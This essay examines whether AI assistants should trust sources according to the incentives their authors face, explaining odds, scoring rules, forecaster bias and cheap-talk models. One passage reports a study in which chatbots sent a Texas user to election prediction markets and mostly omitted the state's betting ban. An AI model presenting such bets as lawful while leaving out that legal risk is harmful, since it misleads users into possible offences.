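# Should language models weight sources by the incentives their authors face?

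## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

An assistant is a language model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers people's questions, usually with access to a search engine or to documents the user supplies. Assistants draw on sources, meaning the people, organisations and mechanisms that claims and numbers come from, and sources often disagree. One proposal is that an assistant should trust a source more when its author gains from being right and loses from being wrong. The usual examples of such sources are insurers, regulators who work from internal data, and traders in prediction markets, which are exchanges for contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Under the proposal, an assistant would put less trust in commentators, who publish opinions or forecasts and earn their living mainly from an audience, a position or clients.

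Suppose a homeowner in Tampa asks an assistant in June how likely a major hurricane is to hit Florida before the season ends. The assistant searches and finds four answers (the figures are invented). On a prediction market, a contract trading at 24 cents pays one dollar if such a hurricane hits. An insurer's rate filing implies a chance of about 30%. A government weather agency estimates 20%. A columnist in the local paper writes that the state's luck has run out and that disaster is almost certain this year.

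There is some reason to trust each of them. The agency employs the meteorologists. The market price may have moved an hour ago on news that the agency has not yet used. If the insurer's figure is too low, its rates will not cover the claims it has to pay. Even the columnist may have spent a week with the county's emergency planners.

The homeowner is deciding whether to buy storm shutters and wants one figure. If the assistant replies "about 25%", it has roughly averaged the three numbers and ignored the columnist. If it replies "20%, according to the weather agency", it relies on that source alone. Even listing all four favors some sources, because the homeowner will probably pay more attention to the top of the list, and the assistant picked those four from a much longer set of results.

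### How an assistant comes to rely on sources

A model learns claims from a very large collection of training text, mostly without a dependable record of who made them. A view that appears on ten thousand web pages will tend to influence the model more than a figure in one rate filing. Users also paste in or upload documents, in which case they have already done some of the selecting.

Web search brings in newer material. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically rewrites the user's question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to outside search providers. After reviewing the first results, it may send more specific queries. It ranks the results by "multiple factors intended to help users find relevant, reliable information", which OpenAI does not name. OpenAI also warns that results can be incomplete, outdated or wrong, and advises people to use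 "an authoritative source when accuracy matters". That advice doesn't help the homeowner, because she doesn't know which of the four is authoritative.

A developer can therefore release an assistant that favours some sources over others without writing any rule about them, because the training text and the search ranking set its preferences by default.

### Odds and the weight of a statement

Comparing the four answers requires some arithmetic with probabilities and odds. A probability runs from 0 to 1. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.2 divided by 0.8, which is 0.25, or 1 to 4. The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds.

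A market price converts easily into a rough probability. If a contract costs 24 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens, a trader who believes the true chance is 35% expects to gain 11 cents on each one, so she buys, which pushes the price up. Traders who think 24% is too high sell, and the price settles where the two sides balance. Vincent points out in *Prediction Markets, News Reporting and Ethical Stakes* that traders with more money move the price more, so it reflects an average of beliefs weighted by wealth. He also warns journalists against confusing a market price with a poll. A candidate at 60% in a poll has the stated support of 60% of the people sampled, which could make victory nearly certain, while a candidate at 60 cents in a market has a 60% chance of winning in the traders' collective estimate. An assistant that reads "60%" on a web page has to know whether the figure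 comes from a poll or a market.

The columnist gave no number, but her column may still be evidence. How much it counts for depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule for using it comes from Bayes' theorem:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the assistant starts with a 20% probability of a major hurricane, or odds of 0.25, and the columnist publishes an alarming column in 90% of the years that bring one and 60% of the years that do not. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5, so the new odds are 0.375, a probability of about 27%. Although she wrote "all but certain", her column raises the assistant's estimate by only seven percentage points. If she wrote the same column every June regardless, the ratio would be 1 and the column would not change the estimate, even if she were sincere.

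Now suppose the weather agency raises its estimate in August, as it does in 80% of hurricane years and 20% of other years. The ratio of these two rates is 4, so starting again from a probability of 20%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 1 and the probability to 50%.

The weight of a source's statement is how much it changes the logarithm of the assistant's odds. Using natural logarithms, the column has a weight of about 0.4 and the agency's revision a weight of about 1.4. Logarithms are convenient because the weights of independent statements add up. Together, the column and the revision have a weight of about 1.8, which takes the assistant from 20% to 60%. But if the columnist wrote her piece only because she had read the agency's revision, the two statements aren't independent. Her column then adds nothing, and the assistant should stay at 50%, the probability it reaches from the revision alone.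 An assistant that finds forty articles repeating one press release faces the same problem on a larger scale.

In practice, an assistant has no data on how often each columnist raises the alarm in good years and bad, so it has to guess the likelihood ratio from what it knows about the source. The dispute over incentives is about whether knowing what an author stands to gain or lose helps it guess better.

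### How to tell whether the weights are any good

A single outcome proves little about the quality of a forecast. If the hurricane arrives, the agency's 20% may still have been the best estimate anyone could have made in June. Checking an assistant requires many resolved questions, which are forecasting questions whose outcomes are known.

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 70% to a hundred different events is well calibrated at that level if about seventy of them happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a town where it rains on half of all days, one forecaster might say 50% every morning. Another might say 80% on half of the mornings and 20% on the rest, with rain on 80% of the first group of days and 20% of the second. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second forecaster helps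 people tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of an 80% chance of rain scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25, while one whose 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time averages 0.16 on them. So if one way of weighting sources is better than another, an assistant that uses it should get a lower Brier score on the same set of resolved questions.

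### A strong form and a weak form of the proposal

In the strong form of the proposal, the assistant ranks its sources by their stake in accuracy and uses those at the top to decide the answer. A source's stake in accuracy is roughly the degree to which its author does best by reporting honestly and does better the closer the report is to the truth. In the homeowner's case, the assistant would rely on the market and the insurer ahead of the weather agency, and on the columnist last or not at all. This approach is attractive because the assistant doesn't need a long history of each source's forecasts, and authors can't raise their rank by writing confidently.

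The hurricane case also shows where a ranking could go wrong. The agency's scientists may earn the same salary whether their seasonal estimate is good or bad, yet know far more than the people trading the contract. Vincent notes that one well-funded trader can move the price substantially when few people trade in a market. The strong form would still rank the market price above the scientists' estimate unless its defenders add conditions about expertise and trading volume, and each condition brings it closer to the weak form.

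The weak form treats the author's stake as one clue among several, alongside the source's track record (its past claims scored against what happened), access to data and expertise. On this view, knowing the stake still improves the assistant's answers after the assistant has taken the other clues into account. A researcher could test this by giving two copies of an assistant the same sources and the same several hundred questions, telling only one copy what each author stands to gain or lose, and comparing their Brier scores. If the scores are the same, the stake added nothing that the other clues did not already supply.

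How much an author's incentives add likely depends on what else the assistant knows. They probably add little when a forecaster has a thousand scored predictions, but they may be most of what the assistant has to go on when the author is unknown and the question is new. The weak form of the claim, that incentives should carry some weight, is much easier to defend than the strong form. But it can require almost nothing, since an assistant that let incentives shift its answers by a hundredth of a percentage point would satisfy it. Its defenders should therefore estimate how much weight incentives should carry and for which kinds of question.

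### Market prices are already in the answers

AI companies have acted before the debate is settled. In July 2026, ChatGPT began showing forecasts from Kalshi, an American prediction market, in its answers to some questions about the football World Cup. The New York Times first reported the change, and DeFi Rate's *OpenAI Begins Showing Kalshi World Cup Odds in ChatGPT Search Results* described the feature most fully. DeFi Rate is a trade site that carries promotional codes for Kalshi and its rival Polymarket, so it has an interest in the subject, though anyone could easily repeat its tests at the time. Searches such as "World Cup today" and "France vs Spain World Cup" produced a card that showed France at 59% to advance and Spain at 41%, with Kalshi named as the source. Broader searches, including "World Cup winner", and searches about particular American football or baseball games produced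 no forecast.

Dina (2026), in *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*, described the odds as real-time. DeFi Rate found that they differed from Kalshi's own prices at the same moment by about one percentage point, which is too little to mislead a fan before kick-off. The card's presentation of the number matters more, because the label was not a link and ChatGPT did not include Kalshi in the answer's list of sources, even when it cited news stories there. A user had to find the market herself to learn how much money was behind the 59% or how the contract defined "advance".

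The terms of the arrangement are not public. OpenAI and Kalshi declined to comment to the Times, and neither had announced a deal. In *Kalshi Odds in ChatGPT is the Peanut Butter and Chocolate of Things*, Dellinger (2026) noted that OpenAI promises to label advertisements as sponsored and to place them below the answer. Since the Kalshi figures carried no such label, he inferred that OpenAI did not regard them as paid placement. He also argued that the data has little informational use except for betting. That seems too strong, because someone deciding whether to book a flight to the final could use the probability that her team will be in it. OpenAI described the figures as "timely context" and informational only. By late August, after the tournament, its help page on web search no longer mentioned Kalshi.

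Other companies had connected their AI products to prediction markets earlier. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, began showing Kalshi's odds during the American college basketball tournaments of March 2025. A person familiar with the deal said that neither company was paying the other, according to Axios' *Perplexity, Kalshi prediction market partner on March Madness* (2025). In June 2025 xAI agreed with Polymarket that its assistant, Grok, would answer questions about trading there, according to Legal Sports Report's *Kalshi To Integrate Elon Musk’s xAI Into Prediction Markets*. The Kalshi deal in that title instead put Grok inside Kalshi's own exchange. In November 2025 Google added data from Kalshi and Polymarket to its AI-powered finance service, so that a user could ask what GDP growth would be and see the current market probabilities. Meta may run a market itself. Allyn (2026),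 in *Meta plans to release AI-powered prediction market app, documents show*, reported plans for an app on which people would bet play money.

The companies' stated reasons for these deals have little to do with incentives. Perplexity's chief business officer talked about depth, and Google invited users to "harness the wisdom of the crowds". Kalshi's chief executive did call his company's data the highest-quality in the world on future events, but he had a commercial interest in saying so. The deals have given one kind of source a fixed place in certain answers. A product team made that choice, and it applies regardless of what the model would have concluded by comparing the sources.

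Assistants also turn to prediction markets without a special card. Prem and Kshirsagar (2026), in *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, tested the free versions of five chatbots: Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Perplexity's default model. The two Princeton researchers posed as a user in Austin who wanted to put $100 on the Texas Senate race and asked for the current odds and a place to bet, without naming a platform. They ran the conversation ten times with each chatbot, with memory off and no account history, and coded the answers by hand. In 48 of the 50 runs, the chatbot directed the user to a prediction market, and Kalshi and Polymarket came up repeatedly.

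The user had asked where to bet, so we would expect the chatbots to name somewhere, and the result does not show what they would tell someone who only wanted to know who was likely to win. It does suggest that commercial deals are not the whole explanation. Prem and Kshirsagar list Google, Perplexity and Grok as having announced data partnerships with the two markets, but they do not list Anthropic, which makes Claude. Only two of the fifty runs were exceptions, so Claude must still have sent the user to a market in at least eight of its ten runs.

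They also found that the chatbots usually left out a relevant fact about the source they were recommending. Texas law makes it a misdemeanour to bet on an election, although the markets' federal regulator claims exclusive authority over them and the courts have not settled the matter. When asked directly in a separate session whether such betting was legal in Texas, every chatbot mentioned the ban in every run. When the user asked where to place the bet, fewer than half of the answers mentioned the ban, and 37 of the 50 presented the platform as a lawful way to go ahead.

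## What counts as a stake in accuracy

The usual reason for trusting a market price is that traders lose money when they are wrong. But people often lose money because of an event and lose nothing for making false claims about it. The homeowner in Tampa could lose her house in a hurricane, and her loss would be the same whether she had told her neighbors the chance was 5% or 90%.

An author has a stake in accuracy only if her payoff depends on both what she reported and what then happened. Her average payoff must also be highest when she reports what she believes, and it must increase if she works to learn more before reporting.

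### Penalties that make honesty pay

Statisticians study the honesty half of this definition through proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is a formula that rewards or penalizes a forecast based on the outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if forecasters can expect no other forecast to score better than the one they believe, and strictly proper if they can expect every other forecast to score worse. They trace the idea back at least to 1952.

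Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is 70%, and her penalty is the squared gap between her forecast and the outcome, as in the Brier score. If she reports 70%, she pays 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it doesn't, so she expects to pay 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she reports 100%, she pays nothing if it rains and 1 if it doesn't, for an expected penalty of 0.30. For any belief p and report r,

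expected penalty = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

She can't change the first term by choosing a different report, and the second is zero only when she reports exactly what she believes.

If the penalty is instead the plain gap, without squaring, her average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for reporting 70% and still 0.30 for reporting 100%. She should exaggerate, and so should anyone whose belief is above 50%. A penalty for error can look reasonable and still encourage dishonest reports, so the arithmetic is worth checking.

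A bonus for each correct call gives a forecaster no reason to lie, but it doesn't reward her for saying how sure she is. A forecaster who is 70% sure of rain and one who is 99% sure will both say "rain" and collect the same bonus if it rains. Gneiting and Raftery class this kind of rule as proper but not strictly proper.

Even a strictly proper rule works only if people respond to it as the theory assumes. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) found that explaining the incentives of one widely used rule to participants made their reports less truthful.

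### Penalties that make research pay

A forecaster can be honest and lazy. Suppose she puts the probability of an event at 50%, and a day of research would move her to either 80% or 20%, each equally likely. The research would lower her expected squared penalty from 0.25 to 0.16, as with the two rain forecasters earlier. If each full point of penalty costs her $1,000, the research is worth $90, and she will do it only if she values a day of her time at less than $90.

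*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) states the same condition for forecasters who dislike risk: they gather information when it costs less than the gain they expect from it under the rule. So a trader with five dollars on a contract may have good reason to trade on her beliefs but almost none to spend a week improving them. The choice of rule also matters, because the squared penalty can be very far from the best way to reward effort when payments are capped, according to *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020).

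### When one error costs more than the other

Most people who publish forecasts suffer more from one kind of mistake. Suppose a forecaster pays the squared penalty, but multiplied by four when she misses an event. If she believes p, her best report is

r = 4p / (1 + 3p)

For a belief of 5%, that is 0.20 / 1.15, or about 17%. She is responding sensibly to the consequences of her mistakes and isn't confused about the weather.

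The formula is simpler in odds, where she multiplies her true odds by four. A reader who knows the ratio can undo the exaggeration by dividing the reported odds by four, which turns 17% back into 5%, but readers hardly ever know the ratio.

Honest reporting can still be an author's best choice when opposite errors carry unequal penalties. Suppose the penalty is 2(1 − r)³ if the event happens and 3r² − 2r³ if it doesn't, where r is the reported probability. Reporting 0% before an event brings a penalty of 2, while reporting 100% before a non-event brings 1. Someone who believes 5% expects a penalty of 0.093 for reporting 5% and 0.130 for reporting 17%, so she should report 5%. Buchweitz, Romano and Tibshirani (2025), in *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting*, show that many popular proper rules, meaning rules that make honest reporting optimal, punish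 overestimates and underestimates unequally. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020) constructs one for people who want the asymmetry. But viewers' complaints, lawsuits and insurance claims don't follow formulas designed to reward honesty, and when one error clearly hurts an author more, we should expect her to lean away from it.

### The Weather Channel's rain forecasts

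The best-known example of such leaning is The Weather Channel, an American broadcaster and website. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared 169,163 of the company's rain forecasts with what happened at 42 places over 14 months from November 2004. When the company gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. Its same-day forecasts averaged 5.2 percentage points too high over the whole period and 8.6 points from April to September.

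The popular explanation for The Weather Channel's bias toward forecasting rain is that viewers curse a forecaster who fails to predict rain but treat an unexpectedly sunny day as a bonus. Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*, as quoted in a reader comment on Econlib (2014), says the company biased its forecasts deliberately. Silver quotes Dr. Rose of The Weather Channel as saying that with unbiased forecasts "we'd probably be in trouble".

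A fixed ratio between the penalties for missed rain and false alarms can't explain the pattern in the forecasts. If missed rain were penalized about 4.3 times as heavily, a forecaster who believed the chance of rain was 5.5% would report 20%, but she would also report 50% when she believed it was 19%. Yet Bickel and Kim found that near-term forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. A penalty that applied only when viewers had left their umbrellas at home might explain the pattern.

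Bickel and Kim, who worked closely with Rose, suggested a more ordinary cause. The company's forecasters edited descriptions, such as changing "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probabilities themselves. Software then made the smallest adjustment to the probabilities that would fit the new description. Any probability up to 29% counted as dry, so the software seems to have treated those values as nearly the same. Some of the error also arose without manual edits, since people rarely edited forecasts more than six days ahead and the eight-day forecasts still averaged 5.2 points too high.

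Later data makes the incentive explanation harder to apply. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined about 4.5 million of the company's forecasts from 2008 to 2010, made one to nine days ahead. On average, they were about one percentage point too low. Some low forecasts were still too high. *What's the chance of rain?*, a table drawn from the same data, shows that when the company forecast a 20% chance of rain for the next day in the Southeast, it rained 12% or 13% of the time, depending on the season. The company still depended on its audience in those years, so we can't predict the size of the error from that dependence alone.

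We also can't reliably predict the direction of the error from a forecaster's wish to keep an audience. In *Verification of Public Weather Forecasts Available Via the Media*, Brooks, Witt and Eilts (1997) checked forecasts from two media outlets in Oklahoma City, which presumably also wanted to keep their audiences. Both gave chances of rain that were too low, and it rained on about 12% of the days for which they had forecast 0%.

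A smaller habit gives firmer evidence of an audience effect. Bickel and colleagues report that The Weather Channel deliberately avoided forecasting a 50% chance of rain because it believed users would read that as a lack of knowledge. It rained on only about a fifth of days, so a 50% forecast would have been a strong warning, and avoiding it made the forecasts worse.

An assistant using the 2004–06 forecasts could have corrected them without settling any of this, by reading "20%" as about 5%. That correction comes from the measured record. The incentive explanation could at most have helped the assistant decide where to look for one.

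### What resembles a stake

Having money at risk is easily mistaken for having a stake in accuracy. It gives a person a reason to find out the truth, but not necessarily a reason to tell anyone. An oil company that has paid for drilling rights needs to know how much oil is there, but it may have no reason to tell the owner of the neighboring field.

Expertise doesn't depend on the payoff, as with the weather agency's salaried scientists, and someone with a large stake can know very little.

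Reputation comes closer to being a stake in accuracy. It works as one, though slowly, when clients track a forecaster's accuracy and leave if she does badly. If nobody tracks it, she can build the same reputation by being vivid or by agreeing with her audience, and forecasters who make their living from publicity have reason to do so.

Legal liability usually punishes only some false statements. A drug maker that leaves a side effect off its leaflet may lose a lawsuit, but nobody sues over listing an extra one. The leaflet therefore tends to be long, and a patient who reads it learns more about which effects the company wanted to mention than about which ones to expect.

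Having no conflict of interest is not the same as having a stake in accuracy. A conflict of interest is a reward that depends on what the author says or what others come to believe, whatever the truth is. Removing it takes away a reason to mislead people, but doesn't give the author a reason to be careful.

### Four hard cases

A founder who has put her savings into her company predicts that it will reach a million customers by December. She has a lot at risk and probably knows more about the company than anyone else. But her shares gain value if the company does well, whether or not her forecast is accurate, and an optimistic forecast may help her raise money. She therefore has a conflict of interest but no stake in the accuracy of her public forecast.

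Paying her under a proper scoring rule might not fix this, because her forecast can change the outcome. The standard theory assumes that forecasts don't do this, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites McCarthy as stating the assumption explicitly in 1956. Suppose that her announcing a probability r attracts enough customers and staff to make the true probability 0.3 + 0.5r. Only a forecast of 60% matches the true probability once she announces it, and her expected squared penalty is then 0.24. If she announces 100%, the true probability rises to 80% and her expected penalty falls to 0.20, so she does better by giving a forecast that she knows is too high.

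Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that when forecasts influence events, the report with the best expected score usually isn't what the expert believes. For yes-or-no events, they can design scoring rules that bring the best report as close to honesty as they like, provided that the forecaster's influence is limited, but they show that no such rules exist for more than two outcomes. Chan (2022) adds in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that a proper rule can reward an expert for manipulating the world to fit her prediction.

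A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price. Some short sellers bet against a company and then publish a report accusing it of fraud. A short seller who holds the bet until an auditor or a court has examined the accusation has something like a stake in whether it is true, but one who buys the shares back the afternoon the report comes out only needs other people to believe it until then.

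Andrew Left, the founder of Citron Research, was known for such reports. According to Caixin's *做空中概股成名的香橼研究创始人获罪 刑期最高265年* (2026), he made $21 million by buying shares soon after publicly advising people to sell them, and selling soon after advising people to buy. The American Bazaar's *Federal jury finds Citron Research founder Andrew Left guilty of securities fraud* (2026) reported that a federal jury in Los Angeles convicted him in June 2026. Left had testified that "everything I wrote was what I believed to be true", according to Law Street Media's *After Andrew Left, Short Sellers Face a New Question*. Even if he believed it, he closed the trades so quickly that his profit did not depend on being right.

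Other short sellers now disclose how soon they may close their positions. Institutional Investor's *After Andrew Left’s Conviction, Short Sellers Rewrite the Fine Print* describes the notice that the firm Muddy Waters puts on its reports. The firm used to state that it intended to begin closing "a substantial majority" of its position on publication, and it now adds "possibly all". An assistant that notes only that the author has a short position would miss the more useful information about how soon the author may close it.

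A life insurer pays out when a customer dies, while an annuity seller pays a customer an income until she dies. Suppose both privately believe that 2% of the same group of people will die within a year. The insurer loses money if its estimate is too low, and the annuity seller loses money if its estimate is too high. If each treats its worse error as 25% more costly under squared penalties, the insurer will use an estimate of about 2.5% and the annuity seller about 1.6%.

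Both sources have a real stake in accuracy, because competition also punishes them for leaning too far. But an assistant that saw only one of the two figures would be misled. If it saw both, and their log-odds were off by equal amounts in opposite directions, it could average them and recover the 2% exactly. This is a good reason to look for sources with incentives to avoid opposite mistakes.

**The disinterested academic.** A demographer with a permanent post publishes a death rate for the same group. Her pay does not depend on whether the figure is high, low or correct, so she has no conflict of interest and almost no stake in accuracy, apart from whatever her colleagues would think of a mistake. This definition covers only her incentives. Her figure may still be the best of the three, because curiosity and professional pride also make people careful.

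### Questions that identify a stake

An assistant can find out whether an author has a stake in accuracy by asking who pays her, what they pay for, when anyone checks the claim, and which error would hurt her more. The answers for the four sources in the hurricane example might look like this.

| Source | Who pays | For what | When someone checks | Costlier error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trader who holds her contract | Other traders | Buying below or selling above the true chance | End of the season | Neither, in principle |
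| Insurer | Customers, who can leave | Cover at a price they accept | As claims come in, over years | Too low an estimate |
| Weather agency | Taxpayers | Public forecasts and warnings | After the season | Probably a missed hurricane |
| Columnist | Her newspaper | Columns that people read | Perhaps never | Probably a dull column |

Whether a source has a stake in accuracy depends on the specific incentive arrangement, not on the type of source. If a trader buys a contract on the hurricane season and plans to sell it in July, she gets paid for guessing what other traders will believe in July, and the season's final outcome won't determine her payoff.

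## The argument for weighting by incentives, premise by premise

Even an assistant that could identify every source with a stake in accuracy would need a reason to trust those sources more. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. Authors with a stake in accuracy are more accurate on average than authors without one.
2. An author's stake is evidence about a claim over and above the author's argument and track record.
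3. An assistant can tell what an author's stake is.
4. Sources will not undo the benefit by adapting once assistants weight them this way.

Both forms of the proposal need all four premises, but the strong form needs a much stronger version of the accuracy premise. Ranking sources by their stakes makes sense only if a stake usually predicts accuracy better than expertise or data does. The stake doesn't have to cause the accuracy, though. If traders were accurate only because trading attracts people who like to check facts, an assistant could still use trading as a sign of accuracy, at least until careless people started trading for show.

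### The case for bets and exposure to loss

The economist Robin Hanson has made a version of this argument since *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990), where he complained that academic institutions reward people for telling a good story rather than for being right. He proposed that scientists bet on disputed questions and that journalists report the odds as the current consensus. In one imagined case, a laboratory spends $300,000 to measure the mass of the neutrino, quietly bets on its result, publishes, and makes $400,000 as the odds move, which pays for the research. But the laboratory sells its bets once it has persuaded other traders, so its profit depends on their opinion, much like the profit of the trader who sells her hurricane contract in July.

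Hanson also described a real case. Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist, could not interest academic meteorologists in his theory of long-term weather cycles, so he bet against the bookmaker William Hill, whose odds came from the British weather service. Hanson reported that over six months Corbyn won 80% of about 25 bets a month, with an average return of more than 90%. This is good evidence that Corbyn could beat those odds on bets he had chosen, but weaker evidence for his other forecasts. Hanson himself said that the bookmaker had accepted the bets for publicity.

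Another economist, Alex Tabarrok, made the best-known short case in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (Marginal Revolution, 2012). Nate Silver was forecasting the American presidential election for The New York Times and had offered a critic a bet on the result. The paper's public editor objected that this would help critics paint him as a partisan. Tabarrok replied that a forecaster who believes his own odds should be willing to take either side. He suggested that the Times bet part of Silver's salary at the odds implied by his model, pick the side at random, and tell him which side only after the election. Silver would then have no reason to prefer either candidate and, Tabarrok argued, a strong interest in forecasting accurately.

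That last claim needs a condition. Suppose the bet is a contract that pays one dollar if Obama wins, priced at Silver's published probability r, and Silver privately believes p. Buying it is worth p − r to him on average, and selling it is worth r − p. With a coin toss between them, his expected gain is zero whatever he publishes. His forecast affects only the risk he bears, because the variance of his payoff is

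p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

This is the same expression as the expected squared penalty in the rain example, and it is smallest when he publishes what he believes. So the scheme encourages honesty in a forecaster who dislikes risk, but not in one who is indifferent to risk.

The former trader Nassim Nicholas Taleb defends something close to the strong form. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) propose listening to forecasters only if they would lose from being wrong, and asking what they have in their portfolios instead of what they think. They argue that exposure to loss deters people who would hide risks. It also filters out unskilled forecasters, who eventually go bankrupt if they have money at risk, much as bad drivers eventually crash and leave the road. Hanson made a similar point to Hanania in *Futarchy*, saying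 that a good institution should both select people and give them good incentives.

The filter is slow when losses are rare. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a forecaster who has studied nothing announces every January that it won't happen. She has a 67% chance of a perfect record after 20 years. Taleb and Sandis insist that rare events dominate finance and that past data gives little information about them, so their filter works worst on the events that concern them most. The deterrent could still work for such events if the forecaster expects to be around to bear the loss.

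Tyler Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, worries that expecting scholars to bet on their views would become "a tax upon ideas". The economist Bryan Caplan quotes him in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* and replies that it would tax false ideas, along with thinking out loud and then refusing to back down under criticism. Cowen seems right about the production of ideas, since few people would bet on a thought they had this morning. His worry is a weaker objection to an assistant weighting sources by incentives, because the assistant can pass on an interesting conjecture without much changing how probable it considers the conjecture.

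### What a motive does to a statement

Suppose a family buying a house in Tampa asks the seller whether the roof would survive a hurricane. The seller has paid for a type of inspection that is right 90% of the time. Half the time she says "safe" whatever the inspector found, and otherwise she reports the finding.

If the roof is safe, she says "safe" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95. If it is unsafe, she says "safe" with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7. For a seller who always reports the finding, it would be 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. A family that starts out 50% confident that the roof is safe should move to 63% on hearing "safe" from the motivated seller, and to 90% on hearing it from the honest one.

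If the motivated seller says "unsafe", she must be reporting the inspection. She says it with probability 0.45 if the roof is unsafe and 0.05 if it is safe, so the ratio in favor of "unsafe" is still 9. For an inspection that is right with probability q and a seller who says "safe" regardless with probability m, the ratios are

"safe": [m + (1 − m)q] / [m + (1 − m)(1 − q)]

"unsafe": q / (1 − q)

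The motive, m, cancels out of the second line, so its strength doesn't affect the value of the unwelcome answer. Psychologists have built richer versions of this reasoning, in which listeners also infer how much the speaker cares about them. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses one of these versions to test language models.

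Courts have long given special treatment to statements against interest, meaning statements that harm the person who makes them. American federal courts normally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. They make an exception when the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to her finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if she believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited this exception to the parts of a confession that actually damage the speaker. If a courier admits carrying cocaine and adds that it belonged to his boss, the admission is against his interest, but naming his boss may win him a lighter sentence. An assistant could divide a company's report in the same way, giving more weight to the admission of a failed trial than to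 the praise around it.

The ratio of 9 holds only if the assistant correctly identifies what the seller wants. If she has changed her mind and wants to scare off the buyer, the ratio is 1.7 for "unsafe" and 9 for "safe".

The family in this example knows how often the seller ignores her inspector, but a speaker's habits can themselves be a response to how listeners will interpret her. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much she can communicate in that case. Their model covers cheap talk, meaning statements that are free to make, commit nobody to anything and can't be verified. In a standard example, the truth is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100, such as the percentage of roofs in a neighborhood that need replacing. Residents want an accurate estimate, but a roofer who has inspected the houses wants their estimate to be five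 points too high.

If residents believed exact figures, the roofer would add five points. They would learn to subtract five, he would add ten, and his exact figures would become useless. He can still communicate roughly. In the most informative stable outcome, he sends one of three messages, in effect "under 13%", "13% to 47%" or "over 47%", and residents take the middle of each range, about 7%, 30% or 73%. When the truth is at the first boundary, 13.3%, he would like them to believe 18.3%, which is equally far from 6.7% and 30%, so he gains nothing by choosing the wrong message. If he wanted their estimate to be 25 or more points too high, he couldn't communicate anything.

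The lowest range is the narrowest, so residents learn most precisely from the message the roofer least wants to send. The same thing happened with the seller, but more strongly. An assistant reading a source with a known motive should therefore pay attention to the broad category the source chose and put little trust in the exact figure. In the model, talk becomes more informative as the speaker's and listener's preferences become more alike, so the size of a conflict of interest matters as well as its existence.

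These results apply only when nobody can check the claim. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this approach with older models in which the information is verifiable, so speakers can withhold it but can't lie. If the seller could hand over the inspection report and doesn't, the family learns something from her refusal.

### Whether judging the motive is a fallacy

Logic textbooks warn against this line of reasoning. The roof is safe or unsafe whatever the seller stands to earn, so attacking her motives doesn't show which. Hitchcock, in *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy*, reports that introductions to logic typically treat such attacks as a fallacy of relevance. They call this variety the circumstantial ad hominem, which alleges that an opponent's position comes from self-interest or dogmatic bias.

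It is a mistake to infer that the roof is probably unsafe because the seller profits from saying "safe". In the formula above, a stronger motive pushes the ratio for "safe" down toward 1, but never below it. The family can discount her statement to almost nothing, but they can't treat it as evidence that the roof is unsafe.

The philosopher Douglas Walton held that ad hominem arguments are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when they bear on the point at issue, according to Scientific American. *Formalization of the Ad Hominem Argumentation Scheme* treats the circumstantial version as defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn it, and pairs it with critical questions for evaluating each case. The obvious question for an assistant is whether it can check the claim without trusting the author, as with a proof, which is just as valid if its author was paid to write it.

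In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) make this distinction, drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice. A speaker who presents a logical argument wants her listeners to accept the conclusion because it follows from the premises, whereas a speaker who merely asserts something wants them to accept it because she said it. The seller is merely asserting something, and her motive is relevant because the family is relying on her word.

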